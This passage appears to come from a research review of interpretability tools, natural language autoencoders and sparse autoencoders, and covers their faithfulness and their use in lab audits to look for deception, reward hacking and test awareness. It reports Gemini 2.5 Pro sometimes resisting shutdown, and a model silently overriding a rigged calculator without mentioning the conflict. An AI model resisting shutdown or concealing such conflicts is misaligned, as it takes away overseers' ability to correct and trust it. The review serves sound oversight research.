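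Faithfulness is a bigger problem, because a description can give a good reconstruction and still be false. Suppose the verbaliser swaps the words "honest" and "deceptive" everywhere, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. If $\pi$ stands for the swap, then

$$\text{AR}\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))\big) = \text{AR}(z),$$

so the error is unchanged, but a human reader gets the wrong meaning. Denamganaï proves that for this reason no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the related point that a sentence may contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

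In practice, false details seem to be a bigger problem than such private codes, and they are much more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on the small model Qwen2.5-7B in which Claude's initial guesses were deliberately false. A judge found 99.3% of the resulting NLA's claims implausible, yet it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an NLA trained normally. Even for the normal NLA, only 7.6% of claims were plausible by the end of training. Much of the reconstruction may have come from the last part of each description, which usually quoted the final word correctly.

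The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate, especially about general themes. But Denamganaï found that descriptions from two smaller models' NLAs were little help in telling a true account of a conversation from a fluent one with one or two details changed. A language model reading the descriptions closed only 12–25% of the gap between its baseline and perfect ranking, compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation itself.

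Sparse autoencoders have less scope than verbalisers to add things that aren't in the activation. A person may mislabel a latent, but anyone can inspect the simple calculation that produces its value from the activation. A verbaliser is itself a language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. The "trap" essay's conclusion that NLAs fail on both of its scoreboards is too strong, given their success in the hidden-motive test, but the essay is right that nobody can trace a sentence in a description to a particular part of the activation.

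Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true statements briefly at the end of training, which substantially improved the accuracy of claims they could check against the text. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

### What laboratories use in audits

Anthropic's audits in 2026 used both sparse autoencoders and NLAs. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs suggested why the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, which led researchers to faulty training data. In another case, the model ignored a calculator rigged to return 492 and gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an analysis using the older method, sparse autoencoders, supported that explanation.

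Sparse autoencoders also had a large role in the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card Anthropic published in April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of online notes on that card, describes latents for concepts such as strategic manipulation and security bypass, and a method for estimating which latents affected the model's behaviour. *Section 4b* of the notes describes an automated system that sampled transcripts during training and used latents to look for deception, reward hacking and awareness of being tested. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers also used NLAs on Mythos Preview and, later, Claude Opus 4.8.

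One reason to keep both sparse autoencoders and NLAs is that a sparse autoencoder needs only a small calculation per token, while an NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation. Running an NLA on every token is therefore impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

The evidence from other laboratories is less clear. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes using tools to monitor all external use of the model for signs of misalignment, which a company can do with or without interpretability methods. DeepMind's published example of its new approach used a simpler method than either kind of autoencoder. To find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown, its researchers read the model's written reasoning and changed the prompt. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task, the model always complied.

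### Did the priorities slow progress?

The choice of measure affected what researchers learned and improved. DeepMind's team says this about its own work in 2024, and the synthetic tests confirm that reconstruction can improve without better recovery. Progress on a specific failure sometimes came soon after someone measured it. Chanin and colleagues published a measure of absorption in 2024, and by 2025 Bussmann and colleagues had sharply reduced absorption with Matryoshka training. When Chanin told Claude to optimise F1 against known features, F1 soon rose to the level of supervised probes, but the match between directions, which Claude was not told to optimise, improved much less.

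Autoencoders would plausibly recover more of a language model's features now if researchers had pursued recovery from the start, but the available evidence doesn't establish this. Some obstacles have little to do with priorities. A one-step encoder can't compute every code correctly, and very rare concepts seem to need enormous dictionaries. Smith and colleagues said in 2025 that they found it extremely hard to tell the method's fundamental flaws from its fixable ones.

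There is even less evidence that the 2025 decision slowed progress. Many of the most informative studies of recovery came after it, though they might have come sooner if DeepMind's team had continued this work. A better test of whether priorities matter would compare a design chosen for recovery on synthetic data with one chosen for reconstruction, using the same language model. Chanin's early attempts to transfer the improved design to real activations were inconclusive.
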